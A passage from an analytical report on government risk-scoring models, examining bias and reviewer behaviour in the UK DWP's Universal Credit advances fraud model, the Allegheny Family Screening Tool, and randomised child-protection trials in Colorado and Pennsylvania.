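| Reported an illness | reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

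The right-hand column is the best available evidence that the reviewers make their own judgments. Every figure in it would be close to 1 if they simply confirmed whatever arrived, but they refused high-risk requests from couples about a quarter as often as those from single people, and requests from people aged 55 to 65 a little over half as often as those from people aged 35 to 44. They seem to have corrected some of the model's mistakes without knowing there was a model. Another possibility is that couples and older people find it easier to prove who they are, or that reviewers find them less suspicious.

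DWP advises caution about the figure of 49.24. People over 66 can normally get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or because they are moving from the old tax credits, and they made up 0.1% of the requests analysed. But because no group can have more than 100% of its requests referred, the figure implies that the model referred at most about 2% of requests from people aged 35 to 44 (100 divided by 49.24), a rate that DWP keeps secret.

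DWP's ratios do not directly show how often the model refers honest people for review. Calculating that requires base rates, which DWP has not published, so the next table assumes that in each comparison group the model refers 2% of requests and reviewers refuse 40% of those. The other rows apply DWP's ratios to these assumed rates.

| Per 10,000 requests | Referred | Refused | Approved after referral | Approved, relative to comparison group |
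|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 200 | 80 | 120 | 1 |
| Aged 55–65 | 560 | 130 | 430 | 3.6 |
| Non-UK nationals | 454 | 176 | 278 | 2.3 |
| Couples | 166 | 16 | 150 | 1.25 |

On these assumptions, the model wrongly refers people aged 55 to 65 about 3.6 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, counting a referral as wrong if the reviewer approves the request. This ratio depends on the 40% but not on the 2%, which cancels out. If *q* is the share of referrals that reviewers refuse in the comparison group, the ratio is 2.80 × (1 − 0.58*q*) / (1 − *q*), which gives 2.9 when *q* is 10% and 3.6 when it is 40%.

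The table probably overstates the numbers of people. Schofield (2025), the department's most senior civil servant, told MPs in a letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, that the department refused about 7,000 high-risk requests over three years. Campaigners put the number of people scored at around a million a year. That makes roughly 23 refusals per 10,000 requests, against 80 in the table's comparison group, so at least one of the assumed rates must be too high.

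DWP checks whether the ratios move in the same direction. If a group has more referrals and a larger share of them are correct, or fewer referrals and a smaller share, the department counts this as a "good" outcome. It put couples in this category. Yet in the table, couples are wrongly referred more often than single people, even though the model refers them less. This holds whenever reviewers refuse more than about 21% of the single claimants whom the model refers. DWP's test does not detect this because it ignores how far the correct-referral ratio for couples falls below their referral ratio.

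The department conceded that, for people aged 45 and over, the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect". It pointed out that fraudsters lie about themselves, so a fraudulent request in the name of a 60-year-old may come from someone else, and a high referral rate does not mean that a group commits more fraud. This is a fair warning about how to read the referral ratios, but it does not explain why so many of the older people's requests turned out to be acceptable.

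The result for non-UK nationals is harder to interpret. Reviewers refused almost the same share of referrals for them as for UK nationals, and the small difference was not statistically significant. One explanation is that more of the requests made in the names of foreigners were fraudulent and the model was as accurate about them as about anyone else. Another is that the model referred too many foreigners and the reviewers were too ready to refuse them, in which case the reviewers' mistakes would have hidden the model's. DWP's figures fit both explanations. Even if the first is right, an honest foreigner would be more likely than an honest British claimant to have a request held up.

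### What makes a referral "correct"

The fairness assessment sometimes describes correct referrals as requests that a human decision-maker "confirmed to be fraudulent", but its statistical annex defines them as high-risk requests that a reviewer refused to pay. A refused request may not be fraudulent. Dutch officials often stopped childcare benefit because a parent had not answered a letter, and a British reviewer might similarly refuse an advance because the claimant could not produce a document in time. DWP's statistics would count that refusal as a correct referral even if the claimant was honest.

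DWP trains the next version of the model on the outcomes of past requests, including these refusals. Here blind review has an advantage over the Dutch arrangement. A Dutch reviewer who knew that a claim was "high risk" might find fault with it for that reason, and the model would then be trained on that decision. The score should influence British reviewers' decisions less, but those decisions will still reflect any prejudice of the reviewers' own. Retraining the model on recent refusals might well lead it to refer fewer older people, because reviewers have been approving their requests, but it would not correct a bias against foreigners if the reviewers share it.

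DWP also reports that the model is 2.9 times more effective at finding fraud than a random sample, a figure that its spokespeople round to three. To calculate the figure, the department combines random samples of low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". Reviewers decide each request without knowing which group it came from. Analysts then divide the refusal rate among the model's high-risk requests by the refusal rate in the combined sample.

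"Equal proportions" cannot mean half and half. If reviewers refuse a share *h* of high-risk requests and a share *l* of low-risk ones, they would refuse (*h* + *l*)/2 of a sample made up equally of both. The model's advantage would be

*h* ÷ (*h* + *l*)/2 = 2*h* / (*h* + *l*)

which is at most 2, and reaches 2 only if reviewers never refuse a low-risk request. For the answer to be 2.9, high-risk requests can make up no more than about 34% of the sample.

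Perhaps the department meant that it drew the same fraction of each kind, say one in a hundred high-risk requests and one in a hundred low-risk ones. The sample would then look like the whole population of requests, as most readers would expect of a "random control group". But if 2% of all requests are high risk, an advantage of 2.9 means that reviewers refuse low-risk requests about a third as often as high-risk ones. Either the model misses a good deal of fraud, or reviewers turn down many honest people because their requests were sent for review. The control group should help to expose this second possibility, the effect of referral.

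DWP could help settle this by publishing the two refusal rates separately. It would also need to know how many of the refused low-risk requests were fraudulent, but Schofield told MPs that the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure how many requests for advances are fraudulent. It infers the amount of fraud from wider statistics, and its estimate for 2024–25 ranges from nothing to £60 million.

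According to the same letter, the model directly saved less than £5.0 million in three years. DWP argues that its controls as a whole have prevented much more fraud, which may be true but does not show how much the model contributed. Trendall reports that the department, when asked, did not say whether the model had saved more than it cost. The modest savings matter for judging the bias because DWP defends the model as a proportionate response to the scale of the fraud.

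### Keeping the details from fraudsters

DWP's main argument for secrecy is that fraudsters would use the details to get round the model. Its officials told MPs that publishing too much could help fraudsters, according to The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. The argument is stronger for advances than for most benefits. Someone who invents a claim to collect one quick payment can choose any age, household or state of health that the form allows. With the model's weights, that person could design a request to score just below the threshold.

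Fraudsters can probably still learn a little about the score by trial and error. DWP typically pays an ordinary request on the same day and a referred one a day later, and a person who is refused can ask again. This is slower than having the formula, and less reliable because other controls cause the same delay. It does not defeat DWP's argument, but it suggests that secrecy delays gaming more than it prevents it.

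The argument is weaker for some of what DWP withholds. A fraudster might use a list of inputs, but it is hard to see how one would use the model's version number, which is also withheld. DWP left 17 fields blank in the public register entry, citing the part of the Freedom of Information Act that protects the prevention and detection of crime. The missing details also include the model's name, how it works, how often DWP uses it, what data DWP used to develop it, and how the department cleaned, stored and shared that data.

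Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that departments risk "marking their own homework" when they decide what to leave out of the register. The register uses the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act but has no equivalent way to complain and have a refusal tested. The charity had complained earlier, in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*, that DWP described the results of a fairness analysis of the model as giving no immediate concern but did not publish them.

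The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch goes further and wants the government to stop using any tool that shows unexplained bias. Its report *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* says that internal documents show consistent, statistically significant bias in the model, and that DWP went to court to try to keep details of its data risks secret. The group is especially concerned about nationality, relationship status and reported illness, which it regards as proxies for ethnicity, marital status and disability. DWP rejects that use of the figures. The published ratios support the group's concern about nationality more than its concern about illness. The model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, but referred people who reported an illness only about a third as often as people who did not.

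Nobody outside DWP can directly check the model for bias by ethnicity or disability, and DWP says it cannot either. Claimants can answer equality questions when they apply, but fewer than 70% of those the model referred gave a usable answer, which is below the department's threshold for analysis. Age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could measure. Amnesty International argued in evidence to MPs, quoted by Trendall, that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" and then treated this as an excuse.

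Hiding the score from reviewers can be reasonable by itself, and so can hiding the model's workings from the public. When both are hidden, a claimant who appeals cannot challenge the referral, and the reviewer who made the decision cannot explain why the claim was referred. Only DWP's own analysts, or outsiders to whom the department gives access, can then check the model.

### An assurance about nationality

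One such outsider was the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a public body that protects the rights of citizens of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein who lived in Britain before Brexit took effect. It looked into reports that the model discriminated by nationality and closed the case in August 2026 without further action, according to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). DWP staff had shown IMA officials classified information, partly during a visit, and this satisfied the officials that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model".

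This is better evidence than DWP's word alone, because another body saw material that the public cannot see. It is still hard to reconcile with a referral ratio of 2.27. A model can pick out foreigners through facts associated with being foreign, as the Dutch model seems to have done after the benefits office removed nationality from its inputs. The words "or similar" may mean that the IMA checked for such facts, but its public summary does not list the inputs or explain the ratio. The IMA's conclusion also covers only the people whose rights it protects, whereas DWP's figure covers all non-UK nationals.

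When it published the fairness assessment, DWP promised to retrain the model and then measure the age and nationality gaps again. Trendall reported in April 2026 that details of the retraining would come in an "effectiveness assessment" later that year. DWP wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee about that assessment in July, and the committee published the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) on 3 September. The ratios for 2024–25 describe the model before the promised retraining, so they do not measure any later version.

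In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, also asked for some simpler figures. He wanted to know how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of the referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these numbers and stated that DWP does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This can be literally true, because the advances model sends requests to a reviewer who decides whether to pay, not to a fraud investigator. But the reply leaves out referrals to these reviewers, which are the ones that matter to someone waiting for an advance.

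### Other reviews, and the councils' version

The department is now extending the use of models to people who already receive Universal Credit. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that DWP was testing a model to choose claims for Targeted Case Review, a programme in which staff check whether existing claims are correct. DWP says staff will make all the decisions, but they could do so without being told about the score, or they could be shown it and expected to act on it.

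These reviews can be more demanding than a check on an advance. Big Brother Watch expects more than two million people to go through one by the end of the decade. It describes a man who suffered "psychological strain" when officials demanded documents without much explanation. A reviewer who does not know why a claim was chosen may have little explanation to give.

Local councils, which handle housing benefit, have used a system called risk-based verification that hides much less from reviewers. Software sorts new claims into risk groups, and the group determines how much proof the claimant must provide. Someone in the lowest group might only have to prove their identity, while someone in the highest might have to supply many original documents or accept a home visit. Big Brother Watch warns that such automated flags can lead to delayed payments and intrusive demands for documents.

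The official must know the risk group to know what to ask for, so the score affects the work before anyone has looked at the evidence. If officials can move a claim to a higher risk group but not a lower one, they can add scrutiny where the software scored the risk too low, but they cannot correct a score that is clearly too high. An honest pensioner in the top group would have to find every document, even if the official thought the request absurd. Every override would make the process harsher, so a high override rate would not reassure claimants. DWP's reviewers are not told the score, but they can at least look at a high-risk request for an advance and pay it.

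## The Allegheny child welfare hotline: wrong scores that staff could partly catch

Staff at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a risk score but not the inputs behind it, whereas British staff who check benefit advances see no score. The hotline staff can look up many of the same records themselves before deciding whether a report of possible neglect should lead to an investigation. After the county introduced the score in August 2016, a software fault showed staff some wrong scores, and researchers later calculated the correct ones. Few other agencies have such direct evidence of whether officials notice wrong scores in real cases.

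Allegheny County has 1.2 million people and includes Pittsburgh. As Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) explain in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, state law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse. Hotline staff decide whether to investigate or close the other reports, which make up about 85% of the total and mostly allege neglect. An investigator visits the home, talks to people such as teachers, and has 60 days to finish. In severe cases a court then orders the child's removal. A wrong decision by hotline staff can leave a child in danger or put a family through an intrusive investigation unnecessarily.

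### What the call workers saw

Before the tool was introduced, call workers relied on their own judgement. They knew what the caller had said and could look up everyone named in the report in the county's data warehouse, which holds records of earlier reports, foster care, arrests and much else. Workers had hundreds of items to look through. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the county gave little guidance on how to use them and could not tell whether a worker had looked at any.

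The Allegheny Family Screening Tool condenses those records into one number. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the original version, which ran two models for each child on a report. One estimated the probability that the child would be living outside the home after an investigation (a "placement"), and the other the probability that someone would report the child again. The tool ranked each probability and converted it to a score from 1 to 20, so a child with a 20 was in the top 5% of estimated risk. For each report, the call worker saw a single score, the highest that either model gave any child on it.

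If any child had a placement score of 18 or more, a "mandatory screen-in" label appeared ("screening in" means opening an investigation). The name is misleading, because staff could still close the report if a supervisor approved. Supervisors already reviewed call workers' recommendations, so the label mainly made investigation the default and required explicit approval for anything else.

Suppose a report names two siblings. The older scores 9 for placement and 16 for a new report, and the younger scores 12 and 11. The screen shows 16, and the worker cannot tell which child or which model produced it. A worker who knew the rules could occasionally deduce more. For example, a 19 without the label must have come from the new-report model, because a placement score of 19 would have triggered the label.

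Using the highest score of any child in a report also makes large families look riskier. Roughly 15% of children have a placement score of 18 or more, since these are the top three of 20 equal bands. If siblings' scores were independent, a report with three children would have a 39% chance of getting the label (1 − 0.85³). The real figure is lower because siblings share parents and records, but it still rises with each additional child. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, cite Gerchick and colleagues, who criticise this choice for making families "risky by association". Gerchick and colleagues also argue that such design decisions are policy choices, which the developers made without democratic oversight.

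The screen showed the score without listing the inputs, their values or their weights. But the tool used only information that call workers could look up, so the inputs were less hidden than in the Dutch system. A worker could find out that a parent had been in jail, but not how much this had raised the score, so the worker might still count the same fact twice. The caller's account was the main information that workers had and the model lacked.

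### Missing history

Some of the database queries that supplied the models wrongly returned zero, so the models could score a family with several earlier reports as if it had none. A few other inputs differed for more ordinary reasons, such as a change in who was suspected of harming the child. The county discovered the fault some time after the launch and was open about it, which De-Arteaga and colleagues praise as unusual.

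Their 2020 paper covers calls up to December 2017 and compares them with calls from the 19 months before the tool. Staff paid attention to the scores. Among reports with a correct placement score of at least 18, they investigated 58% before the tool and 71% after it. The tool changed which families they investigated more than how many, since the share of all reports they investigated stayed at around 45%. That share probably held steady because the county investigates as many reports as it has the resources for.

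The next table shows what staff did when the number or label on the screen was wrong.

| On the screen | Correct score | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11–15 | higher than shown | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 | the same or lower | about 30% |
| Mandatory label | all reports with the label | 66% |
| Mandatory label | too low for the label | 57% |

Staff investigated reports with understated scores about twice as often as others with similar scores on the screen. If they had simply followed the number, the first two rows would be the same. They also investigated around 30% of the reports with the lowest scores on the screen, but very few of those whose correct scores were that low. Among reports that should have had the label, they were just as likely to investigate those whose placement score on the screen was more than 12 points too low as the others.

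These decisions seem to have been good. The county offered services to the family in more than half of the investigated reports that showed a score of 11 to 15 but should have scored higher, compared with 15% of the other investigated reports in that band. This is a fairly independent check because, as Rittenhouse and colleagues explain, investigators work in different offices and do not see the score.

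Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. Below the top score band, they investigated these reports about as often as reports correctly given the same score, so the review gave the families involved little protection.

The kind of fault probably made the low scores easier for staff to catch. A fault that makes a query return zero does no damage when the right answer is zero, so it mainly affected families with something on record. Staff could find the history missing from the score in the data warehouse. Many had also learned the job before the score was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

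If the screen had listed the score's inputs, a worker might have noticed a zero next to a family with a long history, and the county might have found the fault sooner. But workers might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise both possibilities but cannot tell from their data which is right. In practice, staff corrected many individual scores without discovering that the errors had a common cause.

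### Small errors and a label that was hard to ignore

Most of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong. If the screen showed 12 when the correct score was 13, workers who followed the score and workers who ignored it would probably have made the same decision, so such cases can't show whether staff can spot errors. In the 2022 version of the study, De-Arteaga and colleagues reported that only 10% of cases were off by more than five points. The encouraging results therefore depend on a minority of reports, and they are weak evidence about what staff would do if a model were badly wrong most of the time.

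The later version uses a regression on 23,626 reports from before and after the launch. It controls for the month, the type of allegation and the individual call worker, and compares reports that had the same *correct* score. The odds that staff would investigate were about 1.7 times as high when the screen showed too low a score. This is surprising, because the odds should have been the same if staff had corrected for the error perfectly, and lower if the low score had swayed them. The errors were probably not random. Families with understated scores seem to have been in more danger than even their correct scores suggested, and their odds of getting services or having an earlier case reopened were about 2.8 times as high.

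This weakens the study as an experiment but not its main finding about low scores, that staff did not accept them without looking further.

The evidence on wrong labels is much more limited. The fault wrongly put the mandatory label on only 41 reports. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for these reports as for comparable ones with correct scores, and those that staff investigated were less likely to lead to services or a reopened case. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe this as "a slight tendency of automation bias". The result had a *p*-value of 0.02, which did not meet the strict significance threshold of 0.01 they had set.

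This finding is compatible with the 2020 paper, which stressed that staff overrode the label more often when it was wrong. Staff investigated wrongly labelled reports less often than rightly labelled ones, but more often than similar reports with no label, so they corrected only part of the error. The difference between wrongly and rightly labelled reports is uncertain. With 41 reports, a rate of 57% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, which is more than the difference between 57% and 66%.

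There are good reasons to expect more trouble with labels than with low scores. Workers could investigate a low-scoring report without special permission, but they needed a supervisor's explicit approval to close a labelled one. Call workers also had little chance to learn from experience because, as Rittenhouse and colleagues note, they heard what happened to families only in the very rare cases when a child died or nearly died. The mistakes they heard about were therefore reports they should not have closed. A person in that position might well investigate when in doubt, with or without a label.

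In this study, a "correct" score is the one the model would have given with the right inputs. If the model overrated the danger in poor families because they had more contact with public services, its scores for them would still count as correct. Staff who noticed missing data would not necessarily notice this kind of error.

### Guessing at the reasons

Kawakami and colleagues asked call workers about the tool for a 2022 study. According to Saxena and Guha's summary, the county gave the workers very little information about how the tool worked. The workers thought it was unreliable because it behaved in ways they did not expect, and they played a kind of game together to learn more about it.

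Such a game could teach people to predict the score, but not to tell when it was right, unless they also learned what happened to the families. The rule of taking the highest score makes guessing even harder. A worker might reasonably attribute a surprising score of 17 to the mother's record when it came from the history of a sibling whom the caller had barely mentioned.

Some of the surprising scores may not have been errors. Call workers told Rittenhouse and colleagues that they judged whether the child was likely to be safe mainly from the child's age and the allegation. The tool estimated what might happen much later, using records that contained nothing about the current call. A high score on a report of a missed dental appointment could be a reasonable forecast about that family but a poor reason to send someone to the house that week.

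Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found similar attitudes in transcripts of child welfare caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores and focused on very high or very low ones. When a score disagreed with their decision, they argued that the algorithm put too much weight on the past and on particular risk factors, and that it lacked context. They rarely changed their decision to fit the score, although Wildeman found no principled resistance to such tools. Their complaint about the weight given to the past may have been fair, but people who cannot see the weights cannot check it in a given case.

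### A later version that shows less

Allegheny County has changed the tool several times since the fault. It introduced a new model in November 2018 and updated it in 2019. The tool now estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal within two years of the report, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024).

It also hides the number in the cases where staff would be most likely to notice it. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, a score above 17 on a report with at least one child aged 16 or under produces a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of the number. The default is then to investigate, and closing the report requires a supervisor's approval, as under the old label. A low score on a report with no young children produces a "Low Risk Protocol" notice, also without a number, but staff can choose to investigate without a supervisor's approval.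 Workers see a number only for the reports in between.

This may make workers less likely to anchor on the difference between an 18 and a 20. But a worker who doubts a high-risk notice can no longer tell whether the score barely reached the threshold, information that would be useful when asking a supervisor to set the notice aside.

### Racial gaps, compared with what?

Just over 13% of the county's residents are Black, but about half of the reports involve a Black child. The model does not use race as an input, but it does use records from institutions such as the courts and jail, and call workers can often see a child's race in the data or learn it from the caller. Critics feared that the tool would worsen existing inequalities. Several studies have examined whether it did, and their findings differ partly because they compare the tool with different things.

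The 2022 version of the software-fault study gives the share of reports that staff investigated and the share they would have investigated if the county had selected only the highest-scoring reports.

| | Any Black child on the report | No Black child | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Score alone | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

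Staff using the tool investigated reports with a smaller racial gap than the score alone would have produced, but the gap was the same as before the tool was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that staff responded to the score differently depending on the child's race. The gap was smaller than under the score alone because staff also considered other factors. Staff also narrowed the gap between poorer neighbourhoods and others. The score alone would have led to investigations of 65% of reports from poorer neighbourhoods and 54% of the others, while staff using the tool investigated 58% and 57%.

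Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in another 2022 study. According to Saxena and Guha, the study found that decisions based on the tool alone would have been racially biased, and that call workers reduced the bias by overriding it. Saxena and Guha find this ironic because the county had introduced the tool to make call workers less subjective. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that comparing the workers' decisions with the tool's alone is purely theoretical, since the county never intended the tool to decide alone. That is a fair objection for deciding whether to adopt the tool, but finding out what the human reviewers contribute requires this comparison.

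Their own study measures how decisions changed after the tool arrived, using 79,725 reports, mostly of neglect, from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only White children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Among the highest-scoring reports, the gap fell by 6 points, about two thirds of its original size. The overall gap widened again in later years, but the improvement among high-scoring reports lasted.

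The reduction seems to have come largely from investigating more White children at high risk. The rate at which staff closed a report and a court then removed the child within six months fell from 1.50% to 1.17% for White children, and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black children. Staff had apparently been missing some White children in serious danger. But among the highest-scoring reports, investigations that did not lead to a removal also became more common. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the benefit outweighs this drawback because such families may receive help at home, though families who did not want an investigation might disagree.

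They attribute much of the change to the rule that makes investigation the default for high scores. The software-fault study casts some doubt on this, because staff investigated reports that should have carried the label at the same rate whether or not it appeared. The high numbers still on the screen may have been enough to prompt investigations, or staff may have learned from using the tool to take family history more seriously in general.

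The two studies also disagree about whether the racial gap changed. Rittenhouse and colleagues had many more years of data and included the later versions of the tool, so they could detect a smaller effect. A reduction of about three points is also close to no change.

### Who evaluated the tool

Two of that study's three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract to the county. They disclose this, along with their continuing work for the county and their interests in a data consultancy. Other researchers can request the data, so these ties are a reason to try to repeat the results rather than dismiss them.

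A more basic problem is that Rittenhouse and colleagues treat a child's removal from home as a sign of serious maltreatment when deciding which racial differences are justified. Caseworkers and judges decide which children to remove, and if they remove Black children too readily, some unjustified investigations will look justified. Rittenhouse and colleagues concede that removals can be mistaken or biased, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often this happens. If they are right, the problem affects their estimate of the tool's effect less than their estimate of how much bias remains.

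The estimated reduction in the racial gap in removals also shrank, from 73% in an earlier version of their study to 48% in the published version, where it is significant only at the 10% level. The 73% figure comes from a table in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024).

The county's document summarises a second evaluation, which the county commissioned from Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince of Stanford. They found that staff became less likely to investigate low-risk reports and much more likely to investigate high-risk ones. The racial gap in investigations fell by 32%, but the change was not statistically significant. The tool's effect is hard to isolate because the comparison period, October 2019 to March 2021, included the first year of the pandemic, and the county had changed other policies too. The share of investigations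 that led to an open case fell by 20% for neglect reports and 18% for abuse reports. The county must investigate abuse reports whatever the score, so the tool is very unlikely to have been the main cause. Field experiments such as *Better Together?* (2025) avoid much of this difficulty by controlling which cases come with a score.

Their first evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), found more mixed results. It counted a decision to investigate as accurate if it led to further action, and a decision to close a report as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports* quotes the evaluation's conclusion that accuracy had increased for the children staff investigated and "may have slightly decreased" for the others. It also quotes Richard Wexler of the National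 Coalition for Child Protection Reform, who argued that such tools magnify the biases of the people who build them.

Similar worries led other places to give up on predictive tools. Ho and Burke (2022), in *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, reported doubts about the Allegheny tool's reliability and its effect on racial disparities, and noted that Illinois had dropped a tool of its own. Oregon stopped using one in 2022.

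Allegheny County has kept its tool. In autumn 2026 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still described it as part of the hotline's work, to be used alongside staff's "experience and clinical expertise". The page describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. But the model predicts court-ordered removal, a measure that can miss undiscovered harm and can include removals that a court should not have ordered. A call worker who takes the county's description literally would misunderstand the score even if they could see every input.

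## Child protection trials that switched the score on and off

Allegheny County gave its risk score to all its call workers at once, so researchers had to compare decisions from before and after the launch. Three other American counties have since allowed researchers to compare decisions made with and without a score over the same period. Two ran trials that randomly assigned which cases came with a score. The third county's computer system could show scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones.

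This kind of comparison is stronger evidence than an override rate. Suppose staff see 100 families with high scores and investigate 60 of them. If a high score counts as a recommendation to investigate, the override rate is 40%. Without the score, staff might have investigated the same 60 families, in which case it changed nothing. They might also have investigated only 30, which would mean the score doubled the number of investigations. The override rate would be 40% either way. A similar group of 100 families whose scores are switched off shows what staff would have done without the score.

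A trial can also show whether decisions improved. Because families are assigned at random, both groups should face about the same danger at the start. If fewer children in the group with scores are later hospitalized, the score probably helped, even though nobody can say which individual decisions were right. Staff might investigate 60 families in each group but choose them differently, and only the children's later outcomes would show the difference.

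### Fewer hospital visits in Colorado

Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills evaluated a trial in a large Colorado county that ran from November 2020 to March 2022. The February 2026 version of their paper, *Better Together?*, covers 4,681 children in 2,832 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. The county's social workers meet in teams of about five on weekday mornings to decide which reports to investigate. Each team reads out the caller's account, looks up the family's records and discusses the case until everyone agrees. The teams investigate about 30% of reports.

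Each household kept its assignment for the whole trial, so a family reported three times had a score either every time or never. An earlier trial in Douglas County, also in Colorado, had randomised by team and day. A family with several reports could therefore have a score at one meeting and none at the next, which makes the two groups harder to compare.

For a family in the group with scores, one member of the team opened the tool after hearing the caller's account. The screen showed the household's highest score most prominently but also listed each child's score, so the team could tell which child had the highest. Call workers using the original Allegheny tool could not tell this. A small chart showed how likely a child with each score was to be removed from home within two years. The chance was less than 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20.

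The chart matters because a 20-point scale is easy to misread. About six in seven children with a score of 15 stay at home, even though 15 is three quarters of the way up the scale. Even at 20, slightly more than half do. However, the teams seem to have discussed only the score out of 20 and ignored the probabilities.

Teams did not have to use the tool, but they wrote down the score in at least 73% of cases where it was available. Some teams probably looked at the score without noting it, so actual use may have been higher.

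Grimon and Mills measured the results with hospital records from the whole state, which the tool's developers did not have. Injury admissions were 21% lower in the group with scores, at about 13.2 per 100 children compared with 16.6 in the group without them. An earlier version of the paper put the difference at 29%. The data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 43% to an increase of about 2%. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time.

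An index combining injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). This drop is about a ninth of the gap in the index between children who went into foster care during the trial and those who did not. The share of children with the worst 1% of index values fell from 1.5% to 0.6%, a reduction of about 20 children.

Some caution is needed because the researchers did not plan the last comparison, or this way of combining the six measures, in advance. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans, also lists many other outcomes, including the number of characters that teams typed. With so many outcomes, a few will look promising by chance. All six hospital measures improved, but they overlap, so they are weaker evidence than six separate results would be. The score probably reduced harm to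 children, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

### Better choices without following the score

The teams did not achieve this by investigating more children with high scores. They investigated almost the same share of children at every score, whether or not they could see it, and the total number of investigations did not rise. Some allegations require an investigation by law even if the family has no history. Other families had high scores because of problems the agency already knew about, and 30% of children with the highest score had been investigated in the previous year.

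Teams with the score seem to have chosen different children to investigate. Investigators, who did not see the score, found injuries on about 11% of the children these teams sent them, compared with 6% of those sent by teams without it. The clearest sign of better overrides comes from children who scored 20 but whom teams decided not to investigate. Their later harm index averaged almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean when teams did not have the score, and 0.1 when they did. This difference is only weakly significant (*p* = 0.07), but it suggests teams with the score were better at recognising which high-scoring children they could safely leave alone.

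The teams' notes offer a possible explanation. Teams with scores more often mentioned siblings or custody, and more often used words such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so teams could concentrate on what had changed. But the researchers cannot rule out that the tool mainly reminded teams to consider the family's past. In that case, the exact score and the inputs behind it might matter little.

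Without scores, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, but with scores the rates were similar. However, the sample had only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly statistically significant reduction in health gaps between disadvantaged children and others, but a statistics command had caused an error, and the corrected reduction is not statistically significant.

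### Did it help to know the inputs?

Grimon and Mills suggest that the teams used the tool well partly because they "had clarity on the algorithm's inputs". That clarity was limited, so their explanation does not settle whether agencies should show reviewers a score's inputs.

The teams knew that the score summarised a family's past contact with the authorities, not the current call, and they could look up nearly all the records it used. Their training included examples of when to disregard the score, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse against a child with no history, or a trivial report about a child with a long history. But nobody told them why a particular score was high or low. The developers had published a list of several hundred possible inputs, but their statistical method gave many of these a weight of zero, and they had agreed with the county not to disclose which ones remained.

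The teams therefore knew what information was unavailable to the model, but not exactly which inputs it had used. There is good reason to expect this partial knowledge to help, because a team that knows the model did not have the caller's account can consider it alongside the score without counting the same information twice.

However, the trial did not test this explanation. It compared decisions made with a score and some general knowledge of its inputs to decisions made with no score. No group saw the score without being told what kind of information it used, and no group got a fuller explanation. The teams also made decisions together, which Grimon and Mills say may have helped. Their view about clarity is a reasonable interpretation, and a review of other research on people working with AI supports it.

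Experience in Douglas County gives some reason to doubt it. The county used a similar tool from the same developers, and Wildeman and colleagues studied transcripts of its meetings. Staff had three hours of training, in which they learned that the score used past child welfare and benefits records and nothing from the current report. Even so, some admitted they had not read the training materials or did not know which records the tool used.

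Some workers also expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the tool did not use criminal records. A worker who thinks the score already counts a recent conviction may give that conviction too little weight, even though the agency has told its staff what the inputs are. In transcripts covering 207 reports, only some of which had a score, the researchers found just two cases in which a high score changed the decision.

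The Douglas County teams also saw the score later. They looked it up after their initial discussion, when they had already reached a view, whereas the teams in Grimon and Mills's trial saw it before they deliberated. People may simply explain away a score they see late, while one they see early can influence what they look into. The timing might explain the different results just as well as clarity does, but neither trial varied it.

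### More foster care in Northampton County

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second randomised trial, which covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received a score alongside the usual case records.

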